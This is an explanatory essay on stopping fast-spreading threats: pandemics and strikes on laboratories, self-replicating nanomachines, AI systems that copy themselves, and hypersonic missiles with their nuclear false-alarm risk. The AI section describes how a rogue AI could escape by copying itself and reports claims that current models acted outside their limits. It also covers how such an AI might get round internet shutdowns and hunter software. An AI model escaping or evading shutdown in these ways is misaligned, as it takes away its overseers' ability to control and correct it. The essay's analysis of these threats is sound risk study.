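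Both teams used the basic reproduction number, R<sub>0</sub>, which is the average number of people whom one patient infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, so officials must prevent a share 1 − 1/R<sub>0</sub> of infections, which is a third when R<sub>0</sub> is 1.5. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) gives an R<sub>0</sub> of about 2.8 for the first form of SARS-CoV-2, which makes the share 64 per cent.

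The larger model covered 85 million people in Thailand and the areas just across its borders, and its outbreak began with one infected person in the countryside. At an R<sub>0</sub> of 1.5, cases stayed mostly near the starting point for 30 days, then spread nationwide between days 60 and 90. Longini's smaller model covered 500,000 people in a rural region. Scientific American reported that if officials in the model acted 14 days into an outbreak with an R<sub>0</sub> of 1.4, they contained it 98 per cent of the time.

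| Measures | Model | Highest R<sub>0</sub> at which they usually worked |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs for patients' families, classmates and colleagues, starting after 20 cases | Larger | 1.25 |
| Drugs for everyone within 5 km of each case | Larger | 1.5 |
| Drugs for people near each case, closed schools and workplaces, limits on travel in and out | Larger | 1.9 |
| Drugs alone | Smaller | About 1.6 |
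| Drugs, household quarantine and vaccination before the outbreak | Smaller | 2.4 |

The larger model required officials to deliver the drugs within about two days of a patient falling ill, reach at least 90 per cent of the people targeted, and have 3 million courses in stock. In the smaller model, drugs alone became less effective if officials started 28 days after the first recognised case, when 85 people on average had fallen ill. By rough comparison, SARS-CoV-2 would have gone from nine infections on 1 December to 85 by about 14 December, ten days before anyone had its genome. Its R<sub>0</sub> was also too high for the measures in either model to work.

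These results were probably optimistic even for influenza. Mills, Robins and colleagues (2006), in *Pandemic Influenza*, accepted that officials might contain one introduction of a new strain, but argued that several were likely and would be harder to stop. Putthasri, Lertiendumrong and colleagues (2009), in *Capacity of Thailand to Contain an Emerging Influenza Pandemic*, found gaps in staff, materials and surveillance in the country at the centre of the larger model. After swine flu spread around the world that year, *The first influenza pandemic in the new millennium* described rapid containment of influenza as "almost impossible to conceive".

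In the models, drugs make people harder to infect or less infectious, and quarantine reduces their contacts. Bombing the laboratory after a release would do neither. It would probably make quarantine harder, since people flee from air raids, and the cooperation of the public and of other governments was a condition for success in the larger model. Even when containment failed in that model, it could delay the wider epidemic by a month or more, which would help vaccine makers, whereas a strike on an empty laboratory would not delay the epidemic.

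### Three worse outbreaks

Both 2005 models assumed that about half of infections or more would cause symptoms doctors would recognise. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines three harder cases. All three assume that the pathogen kills everyone it infects and that the government responds perfectly, starting its full response at the first death and offering everyone a vaccine 130 days later. Patel and colleagues are not confident that such pathogens are biologically possible. They chose near-worst cases to set a standard for defences, so the numbers below are not forecasts.

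They measure the damage by how soon half of America's "vital workers" would be infected. Vital workers are the roughly 16 million people who keep food, water, power and similar services running.

| Scenario | Pace | Critical point | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Doubles every 3.43 days | Half of vital workers infected by day 79 | First death |
| Silent | Doubles every 1.6 days | Half of vital workers infected by day 44 | None for months or years |
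| Saturating | Grows outdoors, at an unknown rate | Outdoor air, water and surfaces contaminated within a year | Dying plants and animals |

**The fast outbreak.** The doubling time comes from Hubei province after the Wuhan lockdown, so it reflects strict controls. Infections would grow from one worker to 8 million people in about 23 doublings, or 79 days, at least seven weeks before the vaccine arrives. There would be almost no time for a strike. If the first death came two weeks after the first infection, and the government needed only another week to identify the laboratory and hit it, about 70 people would already be infected, or more without controls.

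In a silent outbreak, infected people spread the disease long before they feel ill. HIV is a slow example. It was circulating by 1959, but doctors did not report an unusual cluster of cases until 1981. Patel and colleagues propose to find a silent pathogen by sequencing all the genetic material in 10,000 nasal swabs a day and in sewage from aircraft at ten airports. They would look for fragments that nobody has seen before and that keep appearing.

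The detection system is meant to find the pathogen before 1 per cent of Americans, or 3.4 million people, have caught it. At this growth rate, the outbreak reaches that size on day 35, nine days before half the country is infected. Nine days might be enough to hand out masks, but a strike on the source would come far too late. The system would not identify the source anyway, because it is designed to trigger a national response without locating particular infections.

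A government might also hesitate to believe the result. Gopal and colleagues doubt that governments would take politically damaging measures when nobody is in hospital and only scientists are alarmed. It would be even harder to persuade a cabinet to bomb another country on that evidence. Gopal and colleagues also say that nobody would normally look for signs of engineering in such a virus, because laboratories rarely sequence samples from people who seem to have a cold.

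**Mirror bacteria.** Many of the molecules of life, such as proteins and DNA, can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but organisms use only one of the two. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms made from the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the microbes that eat bacteria, work partly by recognising the shapes of molecules, so they might fail to recognise mirror bacteria. Some of these bacteria could then grow outdoors without predators keeping them in check, and infect people and a wide range of plants and animals.

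Patel and colleagues use mirror bacteria as their example of the saturating scenario. Nothing like it has happened, so they assume that contamination would peak after one year. That is much longer than 44 days, but a strike would have to come long before the peak. Bacteria growing in soil or water will continue to multiply whatever happens to the laboratory, and asking infected people to stay at home would not stop them. Bombing is also most dangerous in this scenario, because the escape of even a tiny fraction of the stock might establish a population outdoors.

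### Tracing an outbreak to a laboratory

To justify a strike after a release, a government would need to know that the disease came from a laboratory, and which one. Investigators would also have to establish whether the pathogen was natural or engineered, and whether it escaped by accident or was released deliberately. These questions are separate, so signs of engineering in a genome may reveal little about who engineered it.

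The tools for tracing an engineered pathogen to its source are immature. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, argue that rapid attribution will be critical to national security and recommend that the United States build the capability. They want health, agriculture, intelligence and police agencies to share data securely. They want FELIX, a government research programme that detects signs of genetic engineering, to become a permanent service.

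Investigations of past outbreaks have been slow. Moscow did not admit to its weapons programme until 13 years after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak. The origin of SARS-CoV-2 is still in dispute seven years after it began to spread. Pekar and colleagues needed genomes from four months of the epidemic just to estimate when it began, and they did not publish until March 2021.

An outbreak can keep spreading during the investigation. In 30 days, which would be quick for such an investigation, an outbreak that doubles every 4.1 days grows about 160-fold. One that doubles every 1.6 days grows about 440,000-fold, if there are enough people left to infect.

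Governments could try to compensate for slow attribution by promising in advance to retaliate. Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, accepts that such a promise might deter some attackers, but warns that others could exploit it by staging false-flag attacks to set nations against each other. Esvelt would prefer that governments develop and publicise their ability to trace a pathogen to its makers. That ability could be useful long after an outbreak was out of control, because a laboratory that has released one pathogen may hold others. Preventing a second release is probably the best reason to strike a laboratory after the first.

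### A known laboratory and no release yet

The case for a strike is much stronger when the pathogen has not left the laboratory. Suppose an insider reports that a group has made a contagious and highly lethal virus and intends to release it. Other intelligence confirms the location, the local authorities cannot or will not act, and there is no sign that samples have gone elsewhere. The growth formula does not yet apply because the virus is not spreading. One strike could prevent an outbreak that nobody would be able to stop a month later.

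A simple calculation shows both the force of this argument and where it breaks down. Let p be the probability that the laboratory really holds the pathogen. If it does, let a be the probability that the pathogen gets out when nobody strikes, and b the probability that it gets out when somebody does, whether through the explosion, through infected staff who survive or from samples stored elsewhere. The strike then lowers the probability of an outbreak by

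p(a − b)

Suppose p is 20 per cent, a is 50 per cent and b is 10 per cent. The strike then cuts the risk by 8 percentage points. COVID-19 killed perhaps 20 million people by the end of 2022, according to Gopal and colleagues, so cutting the risk of a similar pandemic by that much would save an average of 1.6 million lives. On these figures bombing looks justified even though the building is four times as likely to be harmless as dangerous. Someone who accepts this reasoning would have to be willing to bomb several harmless laboratories for each dangerous one, and would also have to count the patients who lose medicines, as at al-Shifa, and the risk of war.

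The sign of a − b matters more than the size of p. An ordinary high-security laboratory might have a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak over some period (a). If bombing it carries a 10 per cent chance of release (b), the strike makes an outbreak more likely, however certain the attacker is about what is inside. Only a laboratory whose staff intend a release or are extremely careless has a high enough a. Intentions are harder to learn than what a laboratory stores, and people who are or claim to be insiders are not always reliable. Vladimir Pasechnik told the truth about the Soviet programme, but Curveball lied about the Iraqi one.

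Estimating b is no easier. Going by Pekar and colleagues' simulations, most small leaks of a virus like SARS-CoV-2 would die out, which favours the attacker. But the first patients would be hard to find and isolate in a bombed district. The attacker must also be confident that there are no copies of the pathogen elsewhere. The laboratory may have sent samples to colleagues, and the genetic sequence may be stored on other computers.

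Local police action is usually a less destructive option than a foreign strike. Esvelt argues that powerful states share an overriding interest in keeping pandemic agents out of other hands, since such agents spread indiscriminately and have little military use, and that even rogue states would not want others to have them. A government that receives a credible warning about a private group on its territory therefore has good reason to send in its own police, who can seize the samples and find out whether the warning was true. That leaves foreign strikes for places where the local government cannot or will not act, and a strike there also risks escalation if that government has nuclear weapons.

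### Early detection and resilience

The other way to deal with an outbreak is to limit the damage it does, wherever it starts. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call this "deterrence by resilience". Ordinary deterrence threatens to punish an attacker, which requires knowing who the attacker was. Resilience makes an attack less likely to achieve anything. It does not depend on tracing the source, and it also works against accidents and natural diseases. The group's proposals include a nationwide monitoring system that covers sewage and can recognise unknown pathogens, a trust fund to pay for it between emergencies, and a "warm start" for the response.

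Esvelt proposes that countries sequence sewage at major airports every day and share the results. An American system covering all 328 ports of entry could probably cost less than a billion dollars a year. The Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 infected about a quarter of North Americans within 100 days of its sequencing, according to Gopal and colleagues, while the American target for making a new vaccine widely available is 130 days. Because vaccines come too late, Esvelt also wants better protective masks for essential workers and overhead ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne microbes.

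Patel and colleagues estimate how much protection the fast scenario demands. For workers at high risk, such as hospital staff, three numbers multiplied together must come to at least 100,000 per hour. These are the factor by which a worker's mask reduces what they breathe in, the factor by which an infected person's mask reduces what they breathe out, and the number of times per hour that filters or lamps in effect replace the air. A reusable rubber respirator that filters in both directions might achieve a factor of 200 each way. Then 2.5 air changes an hour are enough, because

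200 × 200 × 2.5 = 100,000

Respirators for all 16 million vital workers would cost about $800 million if the government bought them within a year, and 10 million portable air filters would cost about $1 billion. The two monitoring systems for silent pathogens would cost roughly $130 million a year each. These rough figures leave out storage and replacement, but they are small for a defence programme. The equipment could also make a strike less tempting, since a government that can protect its people for a few months has time to check a warning before acting on it.

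Supporters of resilience mostly admit that it has weaknesses. The RAND calculation assumes that everyone obeys the rules and that no one stays away from work out of fear. Gopal and colleagues expect that in a real epidemic, essential workers may refuse to work if they believe the risk is too high, even while cases are falling. A monitoring system can flag an unknown sequence but cannot determine how dangerous it is, so in the silent scenario officials would have to impose severe restrictions based only on suspicion.

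Deterrence may also fail against the people most likely to use such a weapon. Esvelt thinks threats can deter states and, to some extent, extremists who want to coerce somebody, but not zealots, whose goal is mass death. Zealots would give up only if they were convinced that every method open to them would fail, and no country's defences are near that standard. Until defences reach it, Esvelt wants intelligence agencies to watch for links between zealots and people with the relevant skills.

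Plans for protecting people from mirror bacteria are only rough. Patel and colleagues describe housing the whole American population in sealed shelters with filtered air, which would have to last at least a year, and giving fully enclosed suits to workers who go outside. They do not claim this would be enough. Most of the world could afford much less, and Esvelt thinks adequate defences are unlikely to reach all of humanity in the near or medium term.

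## Self-replicating machines and AI systems that copy themselves

Machines and software could in principle multiply much as a virus does. Since the 1980s some writers on technology have worried about "grey goo", microscopic robots that would consume living matter and turn it into more of themselves. No such machine exists, and nobody knows how to build one. An AI system that spread itself to computers around the world is the nearer danger, because AI systems already exist and a copy works as well as the original.

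### How fast grey goo could spread

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build objects by fixing molecules in place one at a time. A single machine would need thousands of years to make anything large enough to see, so the machines would first have to build copies of themselves. Drexler warned that a version able to survive outdoors could outcompete real bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

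Freitas (2000) examined what would limit such machines in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" is his word for the consumption of an ecosystem. He estimated that the simplest machine able to digest every kind of living matter would copy itself in about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If nothing slowed them, one machine's descendants would use up the carbon in every living thing on Earth in about two hours.

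Distance would slow the machines, which would need about a month to drift on the wind from one release site to the whole planet, but heat would slow them more. Freitas assumed that turning living matter into a kilogram of new machines would give off about 100 megajoules, roughly five times what a kilogram of wood releases when it burns. In his model the Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster only if its surface is hotter.

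Freitas looked at the last doubling, in which the machines consume the half of living matter that remains. If this releases an amount of heat E, the shortest time it can take without pushing the surface above a temperature T is

t = E / (P<sub>out</sub> − P<sub>sun</sub>)

where P<sub>out</sub> is the power the Earth radiates at temperature T and P<sub>sun</sub> is the power it absorbs from sunlight. E comes to about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. Without the machines, the simplified Earth in this model has an average temperature of about 8°C. At 12°C it radiates about 10<sup>16</sup> watts more than it absorbs, so the last doubling takes about 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or 19 months. Faster machines would make the planet much hotter.

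| Average surface temperature | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months |
| 27°C | 4 months |
| 47°C | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 100°C | 12 days |

Freitas's best-known figure is 20 months, for grey goo that warms the planet by about 4°C, which he took to be near the level at which climate monitoring would notice it immediately. Machines slow enough to escape thermal monitoring would need many years, and plants would meanwhile regrow part of what the machines had consumed. The 20 months also seems to cover only the last doubling. Freitas writes elsewhere in the paper that heat limits growth for about twice as long as the last doubling takes, which would make that period more than three years.

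All these times depend on Freitas's assumption that the machines would waste 100 megajoules per kilogram. If they wasted only 1 megajoule per kilogram, the last doubling at 12°C would take six days. Freitas knew of no design that efficient. Living things spend about 38 megajoules on each kilogram of carbon they fix, so his assumption is reasonable, but it is a guess about machines that nobody has designed.

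One of Freitas's scenarios leaves far less time. Airborne machines that use sunlight and carbon dioxide to multiply could darken the sky. Instruments would detect them when they blocked about 1 per cent of sunlight, and about three and a half hours later they would block all of it. Better dust monitors might detect a hundred-millionth of the final amount, but at the same growth rate this would give only about 14 hours' warning. He thought defenders could still catch up, because machines that filled the sky would shade one another and stop multiplying exponentially.

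Even the 20 months would be of little use to an air force, because they come at the end, when the machines are already everywhere. Early on, if the machines doubled every 100 seconds, a strike that destroyed all but one in a billion would set them back by only thirty doublings, or 50 minutes. People could use the later months only to clean up. Freitas imagined doing this with swarms of defensive robots that could not copy themselves, but those do not exist either. He also recommended constant infrared surveillance by satellite and an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and reproduce on their own. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Ralph Merkle opposed a wider ban on molecular nanotechnology research because they thought it would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups working on defences.

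Drexler came to think that manufacturers would not need to build anything like grey goo. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that the productive machines could stay fixed inside a factory, unable to move about or feed on natural materials. Vandermolen (2006) explains in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* that a machine in such a factory could build others like itself, but only while people supplied its materials and controlled it from outside. A free-living machine would have to carry its own control, propulsion, communication and navigation systems, which would make it harder to build and less efficient.

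This is a good answer to the fear of an accident, and Freitas also thought an accident highly unlikely. It does not rule out someone building a free-living replicator on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler thought this would be very difficult and offer little reward, and they worried more about the ordinary weapons that molecular factories could make. Some chemists doubted that even the factories were possible. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley called Drexler's molecular assemblers impossible.

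### Why rival states might strike first

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) argues that molecular factories could start a war even if they never leaked anything, because of how fast they could make more factories. If the machines copied themselves in about 15 minutes, a state could turn its available raw materials and energy into weapons in as little as a day. A rival would fall behind by roughly a factor of two for each generation of copying it missed, so starting one hour late would leave it sixteen times weaker.

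Both sides would therefore want to start building first. The leader's advantage would last only a few hours, because the gap would narrow once both sides ran short of materials, so the leader would have a strong reason to use it. An established power that saw a smaller competitor building quickly might also attack before the competitor overtook it. Gubrud calls that attack preemptive, but it would be preventive if the competitor had no plan to attack. Fearon's commitment problem is especially severe here, because the balance of power could shift within hours and neither side could rely much on promises made beforehand.

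Gubrud expected the danger to continue after the build-up. Rival forces would mix in places that nobody owns, such as the oceans and space. An attacker could order its weapons to fire everywhere at the same moment, while the victim's warning could travel no faster than light. As the weapons multiplied and the distance between them shrank, the advantage of firing first would grow.

Gubrud thought, however, that nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until molecular machines were highly refined, and he doubted that politicians would dare attack a large nuclear arsenal. But he also thought deep shelters, cheap interceptors and tiny sabotage devices could eventually weaken that deterrent, and that a state falling behind might respond by building many more warheads.

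The 15-minute figure is the other weak point. Gubrud himself expected early systems to be slower and to need special facilities and materials, and Vandermolen estimates that a build-up would take weeks or months. Governments would then have time to negotiate, and the early factories would be the easiest to monitor or bomb. Gubrud preferred monitoring. He proposed that states let treaty partners watch their territory for preparations for mass production, ban weapons in orbit and eventually join a single international security system.

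Treder (2005) argued in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* that states able to make everything at home would trade less and so have less reason to keep the peace. They would also find it nearly impossible to know how many weapons a neighbour could make. Treder thought this uncertainty might make governments cautious, but might also tempt them to strike before the technology spread.

Gubrud thought the argument held even without molecular machines. If AI could do every job in mines, factories and design offices, an automated economy could also build copies of itself, though more slowly. This version requires only AI and robots that can replace human workers, whereas molecular factories may never exist.

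### Why a strike on one data centre would leave the copies

A trained AI model is a file of numbers together with the software that runs it. Copying the file leaves the original intact, and each copy can do everything the original can. Sending a one-terabyte file over a line that carries one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. In 1998, American missiles hit al-Shifa about ten and a half hours after President Clinton's final approval. If the original and every copy kept sending out new copies at that speed, one at a time, there would be 16 after ten and a half hours, including the original, and more if the copying had begun during the days of analysis before the approval.

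Destroying the original data centre would leave copies elsewhere intact. A copy can survive without running, as a file on a disk, much as a culture from one of Iraq's opened vials could be kept in a freezer. Bombing could also destroy the records of where copies had gone, making them harder to find. A strike before any copy had left, as some proposals for stopping a rival's AI project envisage, would avoid this problem.

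A military strike on an AI system may have no single building to target, even before the system copies itself. Keating (2026) points out in the Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI* that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. Stopping a model that had copied itself further might mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

AI systems need compute to run, which limits how many copies they can make. The largest models run on specialised chips, most of which are in data centres whose owners governments can identify. If copies could run only in those data centres, the owners could switch the machines off, which would be quicker than bombing them and would not destroy the building. A foreign strike would make sense only if the owner and the host government both refused to shut the machines down. If the model could run on smaller machines, or controlled many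 of them, there would be too many targets for any air force to strike.

Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have recently acted outside their limits, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), published by the office of US congressman Ted Lieu. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency shut-offs, but that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

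### What a government could do after an escape

The most detailed look at the problem is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) by Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND. Vermeer assumes that an AI system has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe for humanity and for the US government. He limits his analysis to measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He briefly considers bombing power stations or computing sites but leaves such strikes out because they would be hard to extend to the whole world.

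A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can induce damaging voltages in electronics over a wide area. However, the pulse is close to full strength only over about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. At that rate, covering all of the world's land would take about 1,500, close to the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States.

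The computers might survive an electromagnetic pulse. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to about a tenth, and Vermeer suspects that large computing centres are especially well shielded. Nobody can find out how well the pulse works in real conditions without setting one off. It might damage the electricity grid more than the computers, which would deprive the AI of power but also cripple the society trying to fight it. If the AI then recovered from backups or carried on through shielded robots, people would have destroyed the equipment they needed most.

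Other countries would also have to accept nuclear explosions that destroyed their infrastructure. Vermeer writes that the operation would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike to other governments and their early-warning systems, and that those governments might respond in kind unless the United States had convinced them it was not one. He concludes that this option may not be viable. If the AI's location is known, he thinks cutting the power to a cluster of data centres or a region would probably be better.

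**A global internet shutdown.** This would aim to stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating. Vermeer examines three methods.

| Method | Main obstacle | How the AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The largest network companies withdraw the routes that direct traffic | Most of these companies are probably outside the United States | Routes through smaller networks |
| Operators shut down the 13 root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Three of the 12 operators are based in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan | Stored records, or the numerical addresses themselves |
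| Crews disconnect the main traffic exchanges and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchanges and, counting planned ones, more than 600 cables | Private links and satellites |

Vermeer considers the root servers the most feasible target, because nine of the operators are American and the others are in allied countries. Shutting them down would make most domain name look-ups fail after about a day, once stored records expired. But software, unlike people, does not need domain names, so the measure might inconvenience humans far more than the AI. Any lasting shutdown would also disrupt payments, traffic control, public safety, industrial controls and military communications. People would still have to find and delete the copies of the AI, and organise that work without the internet.

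Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised software for use against an escaped AI, both speculative. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power so that the AI could not have it. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the escaped AI and delete them. Both would need to be as good as the escaped AI at breaking into computers. If people control this software tightly, it may fail against an AI with no such restraint, but if they give it enough freedom to succeed, it may itself escape control.

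Vermeer still thinks this approach is more likely to work than the others. The defenders could run their software in whole data centres, while the escaped AI might have to scavenge for computers and fight for each one. If that is right, bombing data centres could do harm even in the emergency it was meant for, because it would destroy the defenders' main advantage.

Vermeer suggests using the measures in layers, starting with the software, then shutting down the internet to contain what remains, and using the nuclear option only as a last resort. He doubts this would be enough, and concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. The study is preliminary and rests on reasoning about how networks and weapons behave, with no experiments of its own. Its worst cases assume an AI that can run without human maintenance, and a less capable system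 might be much easier to remove.

Vermeer's other main finding is that governments need to plan together before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar lesson from four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. The players stressed fast analysis, resilient infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance. Planning together widens the choice of measures. Vermeer's three options are so drastic partly because he assumes that the United States acts alone and at once. Governments that had already agreed on what counts as an emergency could each cut the power to data centres on their own territory, without firing missiles across a border.

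## Missiles that strike within an hour and the risk of a false nuclear alarm

A government that decides to fire missiles across a border will want them to arrive before the danger moves or grows. Since the early 2000s the United States has been trying to build conventional prompt strike weapons, which the Pentagon first called "prompt global strike". These are non-nuclear missiles meant to hit very distant targets within about an hour. The US Army says it now has one battery of eight missiles ready for use. The main objection has been that another nuclear power could mistake such a missile for a nuclear one.

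### Fleeting targets

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2021), the US Air Force set out a requirement in May 2003 to be able to plan and carry out an attack in minutes or hours, even in a region where the United States had no forces. The need had become clear during the war in Afghanistan. After al-Qaeda's attacks of September 2001, American commanders took weeks to gather intelligence, obtain bases and move ships, which gave the leaders they were hunting time to hide.

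Planners called targets that are exposed only briefly "fleeting". The National Research Council's *U.S. Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (2008), an independent study requested by Congress, worked through several examples, including a launcher about to fire a nuclear missile, a meeting of terrorist leaders, and a shipment of weapons of mass destruction. In 2009 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described two similar cases in neutral countries. Terrorists had shipped nuclear material to one, and a small package of weapons of mass destruction was briefly lying in the countryside of the other.

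The National Research Council's committee found that aircraft and cruise missiles need more than an hour to reach targets more than about 900 km away, even if they are already in position. It concluded unanimously that a faster conventional weapon would be valuable, because a president facing a sudden threat would not have to choose between using a nuclear weapon and doing nothing. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service replied that no president had ever faced that choice, because conventional weapons had always been available, though they might take hours or days to arrive.

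The committee counts from the president's order to the impact, so its hour covers only the last part of the time between detection and strike. Everything before the order depends on intelligence. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, said in 2007 that a sudden strike would need "very powerful, very convincing intelligence", which the government might have to publish afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service, most analysts thought the United States could not yet meet that standard. A target might also move while the missile was in flight. In some cases an armed drone already circling nearby would be quicker than a missile from another continent, if local air defences were weak.

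### The plan for conventional Tridents

The quickest way to get such a weapon was to modify an existing US missile. In 2006 the US Navy proposed putting conventional warheads on two of the 24 Trident missiles aboard each of its 12 deployed ballistic missile submarines. Each of these missiles would have carried four warheads, for a total of 96. One design would have scattered tungsten rods over an area of up to about 280 square metres, which could wreck a building but not a buried bunker. The Navy expected only eight of the conventionally armed missiles to be available at any time, and probably only one or two submarines would have been close enough to a particular target.

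The other 22 missiles on each submarine would still have carried nuclear warheads. Members of both armed services committees worried that Russia might detect a conventional Trident and conclude that a nuclear attack had begun. Congress refused most of the $127 million the Pentagon wanted for 2007. It gave the Trident plan nothing for 2008 and instead put $100 million into a general fund for prompt strike research.

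The National Research Council committee disagreed with that decision and recommended testing the conventional Trident and deploying it if it worked, since it would be cheaper than any alternative and ready years earlier. The committee also argued that a new missile would not remove the ambiguity, because anything that can carry a conventional warhead far, fast and accurately can also carry a nuclear one. Congress never funded the conversion.

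### Dark Eagle

The Pentagon turned to hypersonic gliders. A rocket lifts the glider and releases it. The glider then steers through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. A very long-range Air Force version failed both its test flights. A shorter-range Army design succeeded in 2011 and led to the glider that the Army and Navy now share. In 2012 the Pentagon dropped the word "global" from the programme's name.

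The Army calls its version Dark Eagle. Its reported range is about 2,800 km, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026). In The War Zone's *New Dark Eagle Hypersonic Weapon Details Emerge*, an Army officer gave a range of 3,500 km, which is enough to reach Moscow from London or mainland China from Guam. At either range, a battery at its home base in Washington State could not reach any likely adversary. Dark Eagle depends on foreign bases, unlike the weapon the Air Force had wanted. If a dangerous laboratory were found somewhere unexpected, the Army would first have to move launchers within range and find a country willing to host them.

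Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the programme, said on 19 November 2026 that the first battery was fully equipped and ready for use, according to UA.News' *US Army declares first hypersonic battery ready* (2026). The original target for this was 2023. There is limited evidence that the missile would work in combat. Test flights failed in 2021 and 2022, but later ones succeeded, most recently in March 2026. That month the Pentagon's testing office said it would not have enough data to judge the missile's effectiveness until early 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026).

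The Navy is further behind. It plans to put the missile on three Zumwalt-class destroyers and some attack submarines. Baird Maritime's *Delays impede hypersonic missile integration on US Navy's Zumwalt-class destroyers* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office found in July 2026 that work on the destroyers was two years late and the Navy's flight tests had slipped to 2027. It also reports that production was well below the goal of 12 missiles a year. The officer quoted by The War Zone had put output at one a month, which would meet the goal, but the auditors' account is probably the safer one. The Navy's missiles are planned to cost nearly $50 million each, so the stock will stay small for years.

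The United States is not known to have fired Dark Eagle in combat. In April 2026 US Central Command asked to send the battery to the Middle East for possible use against Iranian missile launchers, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Bulgarian site Actualno. By 1 May President Trump was reportedly considering such strikes. They would be the first operational use of an American hypersonic weapon, according to Legis1. Russia has used hypersonic missiles against Ukraine since 2022.

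### What an observer sees after a launch

Russia, China and the United States watch for missile launches with satellites and radars. The table gives rough times for an intercontinental missile that flies for half an hour.

| Minutes after launch | What the observing country learns | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Satellites see the hot exhaust and locate the launch | Destination and warhead |
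| 3 to 5 | The motors burn out, and the satellites give a rough direction | Exact destination and warhead |
| 10 to 15 | Radars see the missile rise above the horizon and predict where it will land | Warhead |
| 15 to 25 | Leaders hear the assessment and decide what to do | Warhead |
| 30 | The warhead lands | |

A missile fired from a submarine near the coast may take only 10 to 15 minutes to reach its target, so radars may detect it almost as soon as satellites do, and leaders may have just a few minutes to decide how to respond.

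No step in this sequence reveals the type of warhead. A satellite detects the rocket's heat, and a Trident's exhaust looks the same whatever the missile carries. A radar measures position and speed and gives a rough idea of an object's size, but the Navy's steerable conventional warhead would have been about as big as one of the nuclear warheads that Tridents already carry. No sensor can detect nuclear material inside a warhead from hundreds of kilometres away.

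Gliders make the radar's job harder. Because the Earth curves, a radar on the ground can see an object at height h only within a distance of

d = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 km, and the arccosine is in radians. A ballistic warhead 1,000 km up comes into view about 3,400 km away. A glider 50 km up comes into view only about 800 km away, and at 2 km per second it covers that distance in under seven minutes. It can also turn, so the radar cannot reliably predict where it will land.

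The flight path can increase the risk of a false alarm. Many likely targets lie south of Russia and China, and the shortest route to them from the continental United States often runs over the Arctic. A missile taking the shortest route from California to Tehran would pass close to the North Pole and then cross Russia. For many minutes, Russian officers would see a missile that might be headed for Russia.

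The National Research Council committee distinguished between a country that mistakes a strike on another country for a strike on itself and one that correctly sees missiles coming but wrongly thinks they are nuclear. It considered the ambiguity more serious when the missiles really are coming. Russia or China would face that situation in any strike on a laboratory or data centre on its territory.

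In 2008 the committee expected only Russia to be able to detect a missile launch from a submarine for the next five years or so, with China possibly following soon after. China has since put its own early-warning satellites into orbit. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military said the satellites could detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

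### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the island of Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The four-stage Black Brant XII climbed to about 1,450 km, much higher than the rockets Russian crews were used to seeing there. On an early-warning radar on Russia's Kola Peninsula, it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Russian planners had long feared that an attack might begin with a single warhead exploding high above the country to blind its radars.

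Norway had notified Russia and other governments weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crew. The alert went up the chain of command, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the radar data indicated that the rocket would not land in Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen, 24 minutes after launch.

Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, called this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. But Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms control negotiator, argued in 1997 that the system had worked as designed, because officers noticed an unexpected launch, informed the leadership and established that there was no attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks that popular accounts exaggerate the danger.

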